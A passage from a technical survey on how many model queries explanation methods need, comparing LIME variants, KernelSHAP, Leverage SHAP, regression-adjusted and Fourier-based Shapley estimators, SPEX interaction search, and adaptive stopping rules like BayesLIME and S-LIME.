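The main theorem on sample size concerns anchored explanations with coefficients between −1 and 1. If

$$m\ge\frac{(k+1)^4}{4\varepsilon^2}\left(16\ln(2d)+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such explanation has a relevance error of at most (1 + e^(−*c*))^*k* times its measured fidelity error plus ε. With *k* = 5, *d* = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2.9 million samples.

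The number of features has little effect on this figure, which increases from 2.9 to 4.1 million when *d* rises from 100 to 1,000. The length of the explanation matters much more. Allowing ten features in the explanation instead of five increases the figure to 32 million.

Even 2.9 million samples give only a weak guarantee. At *c* = 1, the factor of 4.8 also multiplies ε, so ε = 0.1 adds 0.48 to the limit on the relevance error. On one credit dataset, Koriche and colleagues measured a fidelity error of 0.107 and a relevance error of 0.007, but at the same ε the theorem would guarantee only that the relevance error is below 0.99. They describe their constants as conservative, and the result is useful for showing how slowly the required number of samples grows with *d*.

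#### Why locality costs samples in only one algorithm

Koriche and colleagues offer two ways to find the explanation. Mixed integer programming (MIP) searches the possible sets of features and can prove that it has found the best one. Iterative hard thresholding (IHT) starts with an explanation that uses only the intercept. At each step, it adjusts all the coefficients to reduce the error, then moves to the nearest anchored explanation with at most *k* features.

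The sample count in MIP's guarantee does not depend on *c*. MIP needs only an accurate estimate of each candidate's average error, and the limits on the coefficients keep single errors bounded however tightly the copies cluster. IHT also requires estimates of how the error changes as it adjusts each coefficient. When copies cluster tightly, most statements rarely flip, so the samples contain little information about their separate effects. The variance of each statement falls as 1/cosh²(*c*/2), and the number of samples needed to measure effects of that size rises as cosh⁴(*c*/2). This multiplies the budget by 1.6 at *c* = 1, 5.7 at *c* = 2 and 31 at *c* = 3.

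MIP avoids this burden partly because its guarantee is weaker than a reader might assume. It covers the accuracy of the surrogate's outputs, not whether the selected features are the right ones. If a statement flips in one copy out of a thousand, leaving it out of the surrogate barely changes the average error, even if the model depends on it heavily.

MIP's drawback is computing time. Within a two-minute limit, it proved its answer optimal in every case with up to 69 statements, but in only 2 of 60 cases with 149 or more. IHT never took more than 0.15 seconds, and its fidelity error matched MIP's to three decimal places on 12 of 16 datasets.

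#### From 100 to 100,000 samples

The experiments used neural networks trained on 16 datasets, which had between 12 and 1,652 statements, with ten inputs explained per dataset. At *k* = 5, *c* = 1 and 5,000 samples, LIME often had a lower fidelity error than MIP because LIME did not have to match the model at the input. LIME's relevance error was higher than MIP's on 15 datasets and equal on the other, and the median ratio of LIME's error to MIP's was 1.3. On the credit dataset, the relevance error was 0.043 for LIME and 0.007 for MIP.

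Koriche and colleagues then varied the number of samples on four datasets. For MIP and IHT, the relevance error dropped steeply at first and then levelled off, at about 1,000 samples for house prices and student grades and about 5,000 for Adult (a census dataset) and COMPAS. The remaining error is the misfit error of a linear explanation with five coefficients. LIME's curves were flat and irregular. On all four datasets, MIP and IHT with 100 samples did better than LIME with 100,000.

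The plateaus are good evidence that a few thousand samples can be enough where the theory requires millions. They are weaker evidence about budgets smaller than the number of features, because the four datasets have between 20 and 69 statements and even the smallest budget, 100, was above the *d* + 1 threshold.

Koriche and colleagues attribute LIME's flat curves to its lack of anchoring, but this is probably not the direct cause. Unless coefficients happen to cancel, a copy gets the same surrogate output as the original only if the two agree on every selected feature, so the relevance error depends on which features an explanation selects, not on the sizes of their coefficients. Adjusting one of LIME's coefficients would anchor the explanation without changing its relevance error. LIME more likely does worse because it selects different features, and an explainer could improve its selection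 without adopting the rest of the method.

Clustering the copies more tightly around the input also reduced the relevance error on three of the four datasets. Raising *c* from 0 to 1.75 cut the error by about two-thirds on Adult and by about 40 per cent on house prices and student grades. The exception was COMPAS, where Koriche and colleagues suggest that the network has little local structure because it predicts the real outcomes poorly, with an error of 0.405. This argument is weak because the explanation concerns the network's outputs, not the real outcomes, and a network can predict reoffending badly while still responding to its inputs in a smooth and simple way. Measuring how often flipping a single statement changes the network's answer would have tested the suggestion directly.

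### Placing the queries by design

Random sampling wastes some queries even when the neighbourhood is right. A copy very close to the input gives little information about a slope, because the output barely changes. Stadler and colleagues replace LIME's random draws with a D-optimal design, a standard tool for planning experiments. It chooses queries that minimise the determinant of the coefficients' error covariance matrix, and therefore the volume of the region in which the true coefficients probably lie.

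With one feature, the variance of a fitted slope is inversely proportional to the average squared distance of the queries from their centre. That average is *h*² for normal draws of width *h*, and 4*h*² when half the queries are at +2*h* and half at −2*h*. The second design therefore needs a quarter as many queries for the same precision, provided the model is still close to linear at a distance of 2*h*.

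The optimal design has only a few distinct points: two for one feature and four in an example with two features. Repeating a query at the same point would return the same output, so Stadler and colleagues scatter the remaining queries around the design points with slight random noise, which they call jittering. They also include the input being explained.

They tested the method on a smooth curve with one feature, at 11 inputs, with ten samples per explanation and 100 runs per input. At ten of the inputs, its weighted squared error was lower than LIME's, by between almost nothing and 21 per cent. At the last input, on the edge of the data, it was 35 per cent higher.

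The reported correlations show a larger benefit. The slope of a straight line in one feature affects only the sign of its correlation with the curve, not the size. All runs with the correct sign therefore have the same correlation, and a lower average implies that some runs had the wrong sign. At the input with the narrowest neighbourhood, the average correlation was 0.39 for LIME and 0.96 for the designed sample, which implies that LIME reported the wrong direction in about 30 of 100 runs. The same calculation gives 13 and 10 runs at two other inputs.

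The evidence for a saving in queries is weaker. Ten samples is 500 times fewer than LIME's default for tabular data, but Stadler and colleagues do not report how many queries each method needs to reach the same accuracy. They also set the width for each input in advance by running LIME repeatedly, which they acknowledge would be inappropriate for a resource-intensive model. They did not test feature selection. With many features, a design also needs at least *d* + 1 distinct points, because with fewer the error matrix has no finite determinant. Better placement reduces only the number of queries beyond this minimum.

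Stadler and colleagues expect jittering to help more on rugged models than on their smooth curve, but whether it does depends on the amount of noise. For the ripple function with one feature, queries at exactly +0.1 and −0.1 give a slope of 0.04 instead of 1, because both points fall at unfavourable positions on the wave. Jittering with a standard deviation of 0.01, as in one of their illustrations, raises the slope only to 0.17. A standard deviation of 0.05 raises it to 0.98, but a user would need to know the wavelength to choose that value.

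### What grouping features saves and hides

An explainer can also reduce *d* by giving each group of features one score. Suppose it divides the 50 features of the ripple function into ten groups of five and moves the features in each group together. Each group then has a slope of 5. With 60 queries, the standard error falls from 177 per cent of the slope to 32 per cent. With 5,000 queries, it falls from 7 to 3 per cent, so grouping helps most when the budget is close to the number of features.

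For images, the explainer has to group pixels in any case, but the size of the groups can vary. Karakaya and Ercetin divided a photograph of an astronaut into patches and explained a function that added up the brightness of the face, with some noise. With 300 queries, the explanation matched the true one well when the number of patches was far below 150. As the number of patches grew, the match deteriorated quickly, and it was close to zero at around 300 patches.

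They interpret this as a limit on any explainer. But they computed these explanations with ridge regression, which we would expect to have trouble near 300 coefficients because of the *d* + 1 threshold alone. A method that used the fact that a face occupies one connected area might have worked with fewer queries.

When an image is divided into more patches, fewer of LIME's random masks stay close to the original. The chance that a mask removes at most 30 per cent of the patches is about 1 in 300 with 50 patches and 1 in 25,000 with 100. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on a photograph of a hyena. With 1,000 samples, 50 patches gave a clear explanation. As the number of patches rose to 200, the network's outputs became nearly uniform across the masks, and the coefficients became small and hard to tell apart.

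Rashid and colleagues propose drawing masks evenly across the possible numbers of removed patches, so that some queries fall near the original picture, and then reweighting the masks to correct for the change in sampling. Because of the reweighting, the explanation approaches the one LIME would give with unlimited queries, so the method can reduce sampling error but cannot make the explanation more local.

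The content of the groups matters as well as their number. On scanned documents, Telnoff and colleagues put boxes around pieces of text and covered the rest of the page with a grid. Repeatability fell from 0.875 with one background region to 0.843 with a 4 × 4 grid and 0.688 with a 20 × 10 grid, as expected with more features.

Starting from a blank page, they also restored regions in order of their scores and measured how quickly the network's confidence returned. On a scale where 1 is best, text boxes alone scored 0.764, and a plain 4 × 4 grid scored 0.589 despite slightly higher repeatability. Adding just one more feature, a background region, to the text boxes reduced their score to 0.179.

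Grouping features hides the differences between features in the same group. Ribeiro and colleagues warned in the original LIME paper that some choices of features cannot express certain behaviours of a model, and a larger query budget does not help. In the document study, for example, identification codes disappeared into larger patches.

Giving salary and income tax a single score loses nothing useful, because the two nearly always move together and any split between them would be arbitrary. But a group's score can mislead when its members have opposite effects. If the bank combined income and debt into one feature called "finances" and raised both together, the slopes of 9 and −14 would become a single slope of −5. More queries would make the estimate of −5 more precise, but the applicant still would not learn that a higher income raises the score.

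## Shapley values when queries are few relative to features

With 20 features, an exact Shapley value depends on the model's outputs for all 1,048,576 masks. An explainer that evaluates only a few hundred may still get close if the outputs follow a simple pattern. The simplest pattern across masks is a low interaction order, so interactions affect sampled Shapley values much as curvature and ripples affect linear fits. Each mask takes one query here, unless a method averages over background rows.

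### How interactions become sampling error

For a model without interactions, such as the earlier ripple function, *d* + 1 masks are enough to find every score. They can be the empty mask, the full mask and any *d* − 1 others, if together they have full rank, meaning only one list of scores fits all the outputs. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values* that KernelSHAP's regression is exact for such a model once the sample meets this condition.

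When features interact, no additive surrogate fits every mask. In the loan example, the surrogate with the exact Shapley values is off by up to 10 points. These errors cancel out over all the masks but not fully in a random sample, where they distort the scores as random noise would.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, measure the size of the gaps with a ratio:

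$$\gamma = \frac{\sum_z w(z)\,\big(v(z)-g(z)\big)^2}{\sum_z w(z)\,\big(g(z)-\bar g(z)\big)^2}$$

Here *v(z)* is the model's output, *g* is the surrogate with the exact Shapley values, *w(z)* is KernelSHAP's weight for the mask, and *ḡ* is a surrogate that gives every feature the average score. In the loan example, γ is 0.11.

Let the relative error be the length of the list of errors (the root of the summed squares) divided by the length of the list of scores. For Musco and Witter's way of drawing masks, a standard variance calculation puts the typical relative error at no more than about √(γ(*d* − 1)/*m*), once *m* is well above *d*. With 20 features, this gives:

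| Queries | No interactions | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (10 per feature) | 0 | 10% | 31% |
| 800 (40 per feature) | 0 | 5% | 15% |
| 12,800 (640 per feature) | 0 | 1% | 4% |

The experiments by Musco and Witter also show errors growing with γ for every regression-based method they tried.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling starts from the baseline, switches the features one at a time, in random order, to their values in the input being explained, and credits each feature with the change it causes. In the loan example, switching income, then debt, then job moves the output from 60 to 72, then to 60, then to 48, so their contributions are 12, −12 and −12. Each feature's estimate is its average contribution over many random orders. The estimate is unbiased because the exact Shapley value is the average over all orders.

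Evaluating one ordering of *d* features takes *d* + 1 queries and yields one contribution per feature. With 100 features, 1,000 queries therefore give only about ten contributions to average for each score. The error depends on how much a feature's contribution varies with the features already in place. If the features do not interact, their contributions do not vary, and one ordering gives the exact scores.

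### KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP uses each query to estimate every feature's score. It draws random masks with probabilities proportional to its regression weights. The scores converge to the exact Shapley values as the sample grows. For a finite sample, the error depends on the interactions that the additive surrogate cannot fit.

Mayer and Wüthrich answer an open question by showing that KernelSHAP is not unbiased. They argue that some random samples lack full rank and so have no unique solution, which makes an average over all samples undefined. This argument does not establish how large the bias is when a solution exists, and in their four-feature example it was negligible. Unbiasedness is also a poor guide to accuracy. According to Musco and Witter, an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP from 2021 performed worse than the original.

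Musco and Witter propose Leverage SHAP, which samples masks by leverage score, a measure of how much a mask's output can influence the fitted scores. They prove that every mask keeping *s* features has the same leverage, 1 divided by the number of such masks. Leverage SHAP therefore picks a size uniformly at random, then a random mask of that size. KernelSHAP favours masks that keep very few or nearly all features. With 100 features, about a fifth of its draws keep or remove exactly one feature, compared with 2 per cent for Leverage SHAP.

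For a fixed probability of failure, Leverage SHAP needs on the order of *d* log *d* + *d*/ε queries to keep the squared relative error below εγ. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so users cannot calculate a query budget from it, but it shows that the budget need not grow much faster than the number of features. Musco and Witter note that later work has proved a guarantee for KernelSHAP too.

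They tested the methods on boosted trees, for which an exact algorithm supplies the correct scores. At ten queries per feature, the medians of their squared errors correspond to these relative errors:

| Method | Adult | NHANES (health survey) | Communities (crime rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP as first described | 20% | 19% | 30% |
| KernelSHAP in the SHAP package | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| Leverage SHAP | 3% | 5% | 10% |

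Musco and Witter report that Leverage SHAP halves the squared error of the package's KernelSHAP on average, which reduces the error in the scores themselves by about 30 per cent. The package's version improves on the original algorithm by more than this, and most of that gain comes from drawing masks in pairs.

### Pairing each mask with its opposite

The opposite of a mask keeps exactly the features that the mask removes, and the opposite of a permutation is the same order reversed. Reversing the loan example's order gives estimates of 30 for income, −36 for debt and −6 for the job. Averaging these with the earlier 12, −12 and −12 gives 21, −24 and −9, close to the exact 20, −22 and −10.

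Pairing works because a joint effect of two features goes entirely to whichever joins second. Reversing the order gives it to the other feature, so averaging the two orders splits it equally, as the Shapley value does. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single order and its reverse give the exact scores for any model whose interactions involve at most two features, which the SHAP manual had stated without proof. They also prove a new result, that KernelSHAP is exact for the same models once the sample contains *d* − 1 independent masks and their opposites. With either method, 2*d* queries are enough, so a 20-feature model with only pairwise interactions needs 40 queries instead of a million.

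The remaining error in the loan example comes from the +6 joint effect of all three features. In each order, the last feature to join receives all 6 points, so averaging the two orders gives 3 points each to income and the job and none to debt. The Shapley value gives 2 points to each of the three features.

Permutations have a further advantage when a model is a sum of separate parts that share no features. A single order then gives each part the correct total score, and the only errors are in how that total is divided among the part's features. KernelSHAP lacks this property. In a five-feature example, Mayer and Wüthrich drew 100 pairs of masks, and KernelSHAP gave the first feature a value of −0.86 instead of the correct −0.82, while one order and its reverse gave the exact value. The example has only 30 masks besides the empty and full ones, so software that avoids repeats would also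 have found the exact answer. KernelSHAP needs fewer queries per draw, with two for a pair of masks compared with 2*d* for a pair of orders. In a ten-feature test, permutations were more accurate for the same number of draws, but KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of queries.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing helps beyond order two. They write the model's output for a set *S* of kept features as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each group *T* of features:

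$$f(S)=\sum_{T} F(T)\,(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$$

Each term switches between +*F(T)* and −*F(T)* whenever one member of its group changes. Replacing a mask with its opposite changes every member at once, which flips the sign of terms for groups of odd size and leaves the others alone. Only the odd groups affect the Shapley values:

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

In the loan example, *F* is −9.75 for income alone and −0.75 for all three features, so income's score is −2 × (−9.75 − 0.75/3) = 20. The terms for pairs of features don't affect the score. Sampling each mask with its complement separates the regression into odd and even parts, so the even terms no longer add noise to the scores. The earlier product of ten inputs is entirely even, so this pairing gives the exact scores of zero as soon as the masks have full rank. With an eleventh input, the product would be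 entirely odd, and there would be no even terms for pairing to remove.

Two opposite masks provide less independent information than two drawn separately. Even so, Musco and Witter found that pairing cut the squared error about fourfold or more at every sample size they tried, and Fumagalli and colleagues found that unpaired sampling did worse on every dataset in a test with 10,000 masks. But pairing can make estimates worse when the estimator averages outputs instead of fitting a regression. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) derives the exact condition under which pairing helps these estimators. It is certain to help if the model's outputs never change sign, and it can increase the error if opposite masks tend to give outputs of opposite sign.

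### Subtracting a surrogate before sampling

Maximum sample reuse (MSR) is an averaging method that uses each query for every feature. It compares the weighted average output when a feature is kept with the weighted average when it is removed. The estimate is unbiased, but its error depends on the size of the outputs rather than on the differences between them. If a model returns values close to 60 for every mask, the random difference between the two averages can be much larger than any feature's effect.

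Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, reduce this error with a method called Regression MSR. It fits a surrogate *f* to the sampled outputs, calculates the surrogate's Shapley values exactly, and applies MSR only to what the surrogate missed:

$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(f)+\text{MSR}_i(v-f)$$

The surrogate can be any model whose Shapley values are easy to compute. Witter and colleagues use a linear function or an ensemble of decision trees, which can represent interactions. The error then depends on *v* − *f*, so a better surrogate gives more accurate scores from the same queries. With enough queries, the correction also removes the misfit error that a surrogate alone would leave.

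The method is unbiased only with cross-fitting. Cross-fitting splits the queries into ten parts, fits a surrogate to nine of them, measures its errors on the tenth, and repeats this so that each part is used once for the correction. If a tree surrogate is corrected with the same queries it was fitted to, it matches those outputs too closely and the correction is too small. In most of the comparisons, cross-fitting made the tree version more accurate, and without it the squared error was typically 1.8 times as large. For a linear surrogate, the correction without cross-fitting is always zero, which makes the method identical to Leverage SHAP.

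### Errors from 10 to 640 queries per feature

Witter and colleagues compared the estimators on eight datasets at budgets from 10 to 640 queries per feature. They explained neural networks on datasets with fewer than 30 features and random forests on the rest. The table shows relative errors for six of the datasets, calculated from their mean squared errors at 40 queries per feature.

| Dataset and model | Permutations | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP | Regression MSR with trees |
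|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, network | 6.5% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Bike sharing, network | 7.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Real estate, network | 0.014% | 0.015% | 0.011% | 0.014% |
| Breast cancer, forest | 3.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Independent (synthetic), forest | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| NHANES, forest | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.02% |

Tree surrogates had about 280 times lower squared error than Leverage SHAP on NHANES and about 31 times lower on Adult. They made little difference on the synthetic data and did slightly worse on real estate, where a linear surrogate already left almost no error to correct.

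With few queries, the tree version was no better than the older methods and often worse than KernelSHAP, because the trees did not yet fit the model well. As the budget grew, it pulled ahead, and on some datasets its squared error was several orders of magnitude lower. A linear surrogate's fit eventually stops improving, so γ stays fixed and the error in the scores only halves each time the budget quadruples, an eightfold reduction from 10 to 640 queries per feature. With trees, the leftover interactions also shrink as the budget grows, so the error falls faster.

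A tree surrogate has an advantage when the model it explains is a forest, because both are step functions. This may explain part of the result on NHANES, but not the result on Adult, where the model was a neural network.

Fumagalli and colleagues found more mixed results. They used about 75 to 110 masks per feature on two neural networks, one for text and one for images, and on boosted trees for tabular data. The table shows squared error as a multiple of Leverage SHAP's.

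| Method | Text network, 14 features | Image network, 16 | Cancer, 30 | NHANES, 79 | Crime, 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | 8.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Trees without correction | 4.7 | 1.3 | 13 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Regression MSR with trees | 0.4 | 0.3 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| OddSHAP | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

On the cancer data, Regression MSR with trees had nine times the squared error of Leverage SHAP here, but a third of Leverage SHAP's error in Witter and colleagues' test. The two tests used different explained models, baselines and tree-fitting software. A user therefore cannot count on a tree surrogate to help, even on a dataset where it has helped before.

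OddSHAP, proposed by Fumagalli and colleagues, is the most consistent method in the table. It draws masks in pairs, fits boosted trees to find the odd-sized groups of features with the largest Fourier terms, and then regresses on those terms alone. *PolySHAP* (2026) describes a simpler approach that adds a chosen set of interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression. Including every interaction quickly becomes impractical, since 100 features have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. OddSHAP keeps only one term for every ten masks, and with fewer than ten masks per feature it skips the regression and reports the trees' scores. It therefore offers little to a user limited to a few queries per feature. For the tabular datasets, each mask was also averaged over 50 background rows, so the 11,126 masks for the crime data amount to about 556,000 queries.

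In the same study, Fumagalli and colleagues tested a method that assumes there are no interactions of order five or higher. Its squared error was 50 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the cancer data, but 21 and 15 times higher on the text and image networks. They conclude that high-order interactions are negligible in boosted trees but matter in deep networks. A direct estimate of the size of the Fourier terms supported this. A query budget that works for a tree model may therefore be too small for a network with the same number of features.

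### A guarantee for any model with bounded outputs

Li and colleagues prove a limit that does not depend on the interaction order. Their estimator, Adalina, averages weighted outputs as MSR does, but first subtracts the mean output seen so far. (Only this constant adapts to the model. The distribution of masks is fixed in advance and lies between KernelSHAP's and Leverage SHAP's.) It is enough to make

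$$m \ge \frac{36\,d\,D^*C^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$$

queries, which is of order (*d*/ε²) log(1/δ). Here ε is the length of the whole list of errors, not the error in one score, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. *C* is the largest size of any output, and *D*\* is a constant that stays below 9.9 for the Shapley value. The result holds for ε up to 2*C*.

By the theorem, the budget for a fixed total error ε grows only in proportion to the number of features *d*, however the model's output changes between masks. But a fixed total error becomes less useful as features are added. If *d* features share a prediction equally, each score is proportional to 1/*d* and the Euclidean norm of the score vector to 1/√*d*. Keeping the relative error at 10 per cent then requires ε to shrink as 1/√*d*, so the budget in the formula grows as *d*².

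The theorem gives no guarantee at a few queries per feature. For 20 features, outputs between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, it applies only from 244 queries per feature, where it guarantees a total error below 2. An explainer could also achieve that by reporting zero for every feature. Guaranteeing a total error of 0.1 takes 1.95 million queries, which is more than the number of possible masks. These budgets are sufficient for the worst possible model, so an ordinary model may need fewer queries.

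Li and colleagues also give a formula for the average error, which is more informative about small budgets. Suppose 20 features each add 0.015 to a prediction, with no interactions. With 100 queries, Adalina's typical error is about 0.023 per score, which is larger than the scores. KernelSHAP can find these scores exactly with 21 suitable queries, because it fits an additive surrogate while Adalina subtracts only a constant. An unbiased version of KernelSHAP was also sometimes much more accurate than Adalina on Shapley values in Li and colleagues' experiments. However, Adalina uses little memory and gives good results on related scores that weight the groups differently.

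### Finding a few interactions in language models

Words often matter only in combination. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" express praise only together. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) found that methods that score single words assigned positive sentiment to each word, which hides the double negative. Their method, also called SPEX, searches for joint effects.

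A text of 100 sentences has about 79 million groups of up to five sentences, and each mask requires one run of the language model. SPEX needs far fewer queries because it assumes that only a few of the Fourier terms are large. It chooses masks that sort all the terms into 256 bins and reveal only the total in each bin. If large terms are rare, most bins contain at most one large term.

SPEX then works out which group of features a large total belongs to. It repeats the queries with a fixed set of features switched. The total changes sign if the group contains an odd number of those features, so each repeat gives one bit of information about the group. With 1,000 words, ten bits could identify a single word, and about fifty can identify a group of up to five. The switched sets come from an error-correcting code of the kind used to send messages over noisy lines, and SPEX repeats the whole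 procedure with three different sortings. The number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of features, from about 20,000 for 100 features to about 30,000 for 1,000.

Kang and colleagues measured fidelity as the *R*² between the surrogate's outputs and the model's on 10,000 fresh random masks. On long inputs from three datasets (film reviews and two sets of reading questions), SPEX improved fidelity by up to about 20 per cent over the methods that score single features.

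*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) matches the fidelity of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. Butler and colleagues noticed that large interactions rarely occur alone; if three words have a strong joint effect, pairs of those words usually do too. In two tasks, they took the groups of features with the largest Fourier terms and removed one feature at a time. More than 80 per cent of the resulting smaller groups also had terms among the largest. Boosted trees find such nested effects well because they split on one feature at a time and then split again within each branch. ProxySPEX therefore fits trees to the outputs for random masks and computes the Fourier terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the fidelity of the full set.

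Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times *d* log₂ *d* masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. On average, ProxySPEX's fidelity was 15 to 25 per cent higher than that of a lasso fit to single features. The gap widened with more queries, because the lasso stopped improving once it had captured each feature's separate effect. At the Claude Haiku 5.5 prices given earlier, with 1,000 tokens of input and ten of output per query, SPEX's 20,000 queries would cost about 2.10 dollars and ProxySPEX's between 14 and 56 cents. For questions with free-form answers, both methods need the probability that the model assigns to its original answer, which some commercial services do not return.

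SHAP's *R*² was below zero in these comparisons, but exact Shapley values can do just as badly by this measure. For example, if a model returns 1 when all 100 words are present and 0 otherwise, the exact Shapley value of every word is 0.01. For a mask that keeps half the words, the additive surrogate predicts about 0.5 but the model returns 0, so the surrogate's *R*² is far below zero. A low *R*² does show that adding up the scores of the remaining words is a poor way to predict the model's output when the others are removed.

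Interactions between features can also explain more than individual feature scores. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, and asked GPT-4o mini whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the error most strongly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". This combination is typical of the original problem, which suggests that the model was answering that version instead.

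Trees can also help estimate ordinary Shapley values at the smallest query budgets. Witter and colleagues report that ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP with up to five queries per feature, but less accurate at moderate and larger budgets. Without a correction step, the error from its trees' imperfect fit may remain even with more queries.

The evidence that language models have few important interactions is still narrow. Most of it comes from small models, such as DistilBERT and versions of Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) calls SPEX highly transferable in principle but notes that its tests cover only a few datasets. It also questions a comparison in which SPEX's interactions matched the sentences people had marked as necessary for an answer, because the annotators marked individual sentences, not combinations of them.

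Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when many interactions matter. ProxySPEX also depends on large interactions containing smaller ones. The product of ten inputs has a single Fourier term, so it is as sparse as a model can be, but no smaller group of features has an effect that would help the trees find it.

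## Letting local smoothness decide where and how much to sample

A budget of 800 masks is more than enough for a model whose features barely interact, but may be far too small for a deep network. Users rarely know in advance which kind of model they have, but the first few hundred outputs provide some evidence. An explainer can use this evidence to decide when to stop, where to query next, and which predictions should get a larger share of the budget.

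### Stopping when the scores are precise enough

BayesLIME gives the same scores as LIME but adds an interval around each one. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) also uses it to predict how many more masks an explanation needs. The explainer queries a small pilot sample of *S* masks, fits the surrogate, and measures how far the surrogate's outputs are from the model's.

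The prediction follows from the least-squares formula for a slope. Each mask keeps a feature with probability one half, so the ones and zeros for that feature have a variance of 1/4. If the surrogate typically misses the model's output by *r*, the variance of a score after *N* masks is about *r*² divided by *N*/4, or 4*r*²/*N*. A 95 per cent interval extends *z* = 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the score, which is a distance of *W* = 2*zr*/√*N*. Solving for *N* and subtracting the pilot gives the number of further masks:

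$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

Here *s*² is the average squared misfit in the pilot after weighting each mask by its closeness to the input, and π̄ is the average weight. If every mask has a weight of one, *s*² equals *r*². Slack and colleagues describe *W* as the full width of the interval, but in the formula *W* is the distance from the score to either end. A user who wants the full width to be *W* needs four times as many masks.

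The pilot misfit estimates how rugged the model is over masks, because a linear surrogate misses exactly the part of the output that comes from interactions. Suppose a bank wants scores to within 2 points with 95 per cent confidence and starts with 200 masks. If the surrogate typically misses by 5 points, the formula gives a total of 96 masks, so the pilot was already enough. If it misses by 20 points, four times as much, the total is sixteen times larger, at 1,537, and the bank needs 1,337 more.

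The formula overstates the budget when the number of features is small, because it assumes that every mask is a fresh random draw. If the two outputs of the earlier product of ten inputs are rescaled to 0 and 100 points, a linear surrogate typically misses by 50 points, and the formula gives a budget of 9,604 masks. Only 1,024 masks exist, and querying each of them once would give the exact scores.

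Slack and colleagues tested the intervals' coverage by running BayesLIME with 100 masks and counting how often the 95 per cent interval contained the score from a run with 10,000. Coverage was between 91.4 and 97.2 per cent across two tabular datasets, seven digits and four classes of photographs. For BayesSHAP, which applies the same idea to KernelSHAP, it was between 87.9 and 98.4 per cent. A small sample of masks tends to make the intervals too narrow because the surrogate partly fits the sample's random variation. With 100 masks and 20 features, this lowers the squared error by about a fifth, which alone would reduce coverage from 95 to about 92 per cent. On the photographs, which had 20 patches each, coverage was 91.4 to 94.8 per cent.

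Very unequal weights also make the intervals too narrow. If half the masks have a weight of one and the other half have a weight near zero, only the first half contributes to the scores. BayesLIME still counts them all, so its intervals are too narrow by a factor of about 1.4 unless the surrogate fits better near the input. With LIME's narrowest kernels, where a handful of masks outweigh all the others, the error can be much larger.

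For images of the digit 4, the formula predicted that some would need 200 masks and others 20,000 to reach the same narrow interval. A fixed budget of 5,000 would have been 25 times too large for the easiest images and four times too small for the hardest. After the extra masks, the intervals BayesLIME reported closely matched the requested widths, but this shows only that the formula correctly predicts BayesLIME's own intervals.

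A narrow interval also doesn't mean that misfit error is small. In the earlier debt example, more queries would shrink LIME's interval around −14, even though the slope at the applicant's actual debt is −8.

### Stopping when the ranking is settled

A user who reads only the top five features needs a reliable order, not precise scores. Zhou, Hooker and Wang designed S-LIME (Stabilized-LIME, unrelated to the 2022 method s-LIME) for this purpose. It uses the lasso, which adds features to the surrogate one at a time, each time choosing the feature most correlated with the part of the output still unexplained. Before each addition, S-LIME tests whether a new random sample would probably lead to the same choice.

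If *ĉ*₁ and *ĉ*₂ are the correlations of the two leading candidates, S-LIME accepts the leader when

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of samples, *v* is the estimated variance of one sample's contribution to the gap, and *Z*_α is 1.645 for a 5 per cent level. The 2 appears because both the current run and the imagined repeat have sampling error. If the test fails, S-LIME increases the sample to *n*(*Z*_α/*Z*_p)² and starts again, where *Z*_p is the observed gap measured in the same standard errors. With 1,000 samples and a gap of 0.8 standard errors, the next sample size is about 4,200. With a gap of 0.05 it would be over a million, so the user sets a cap, and near-ties stay unresolved.

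Zhou and colleagues ran each method 20 times on the same input and measured how much the lists of selected features overlapped, where 1 means the lists are identical.

| Model | LIME, top feature | S-LIME, top feature | LIME, top five | S-LIME, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest for breast cancer, 30 features | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Recurrent network for sepsis, 600 features, one patient | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
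| The same network, another patient | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

LIME had 1,000 samples in every case, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 on the forest and 100,000 on the network. The comparison therefore shows that these explanations needed more samples, but it does not show that S-LIME needs fewer samples than LIME would need if given a larger fixed budget. The advantage of S-LIME is that it can detect when more samples are needed without the user rerunning the explanation many times.

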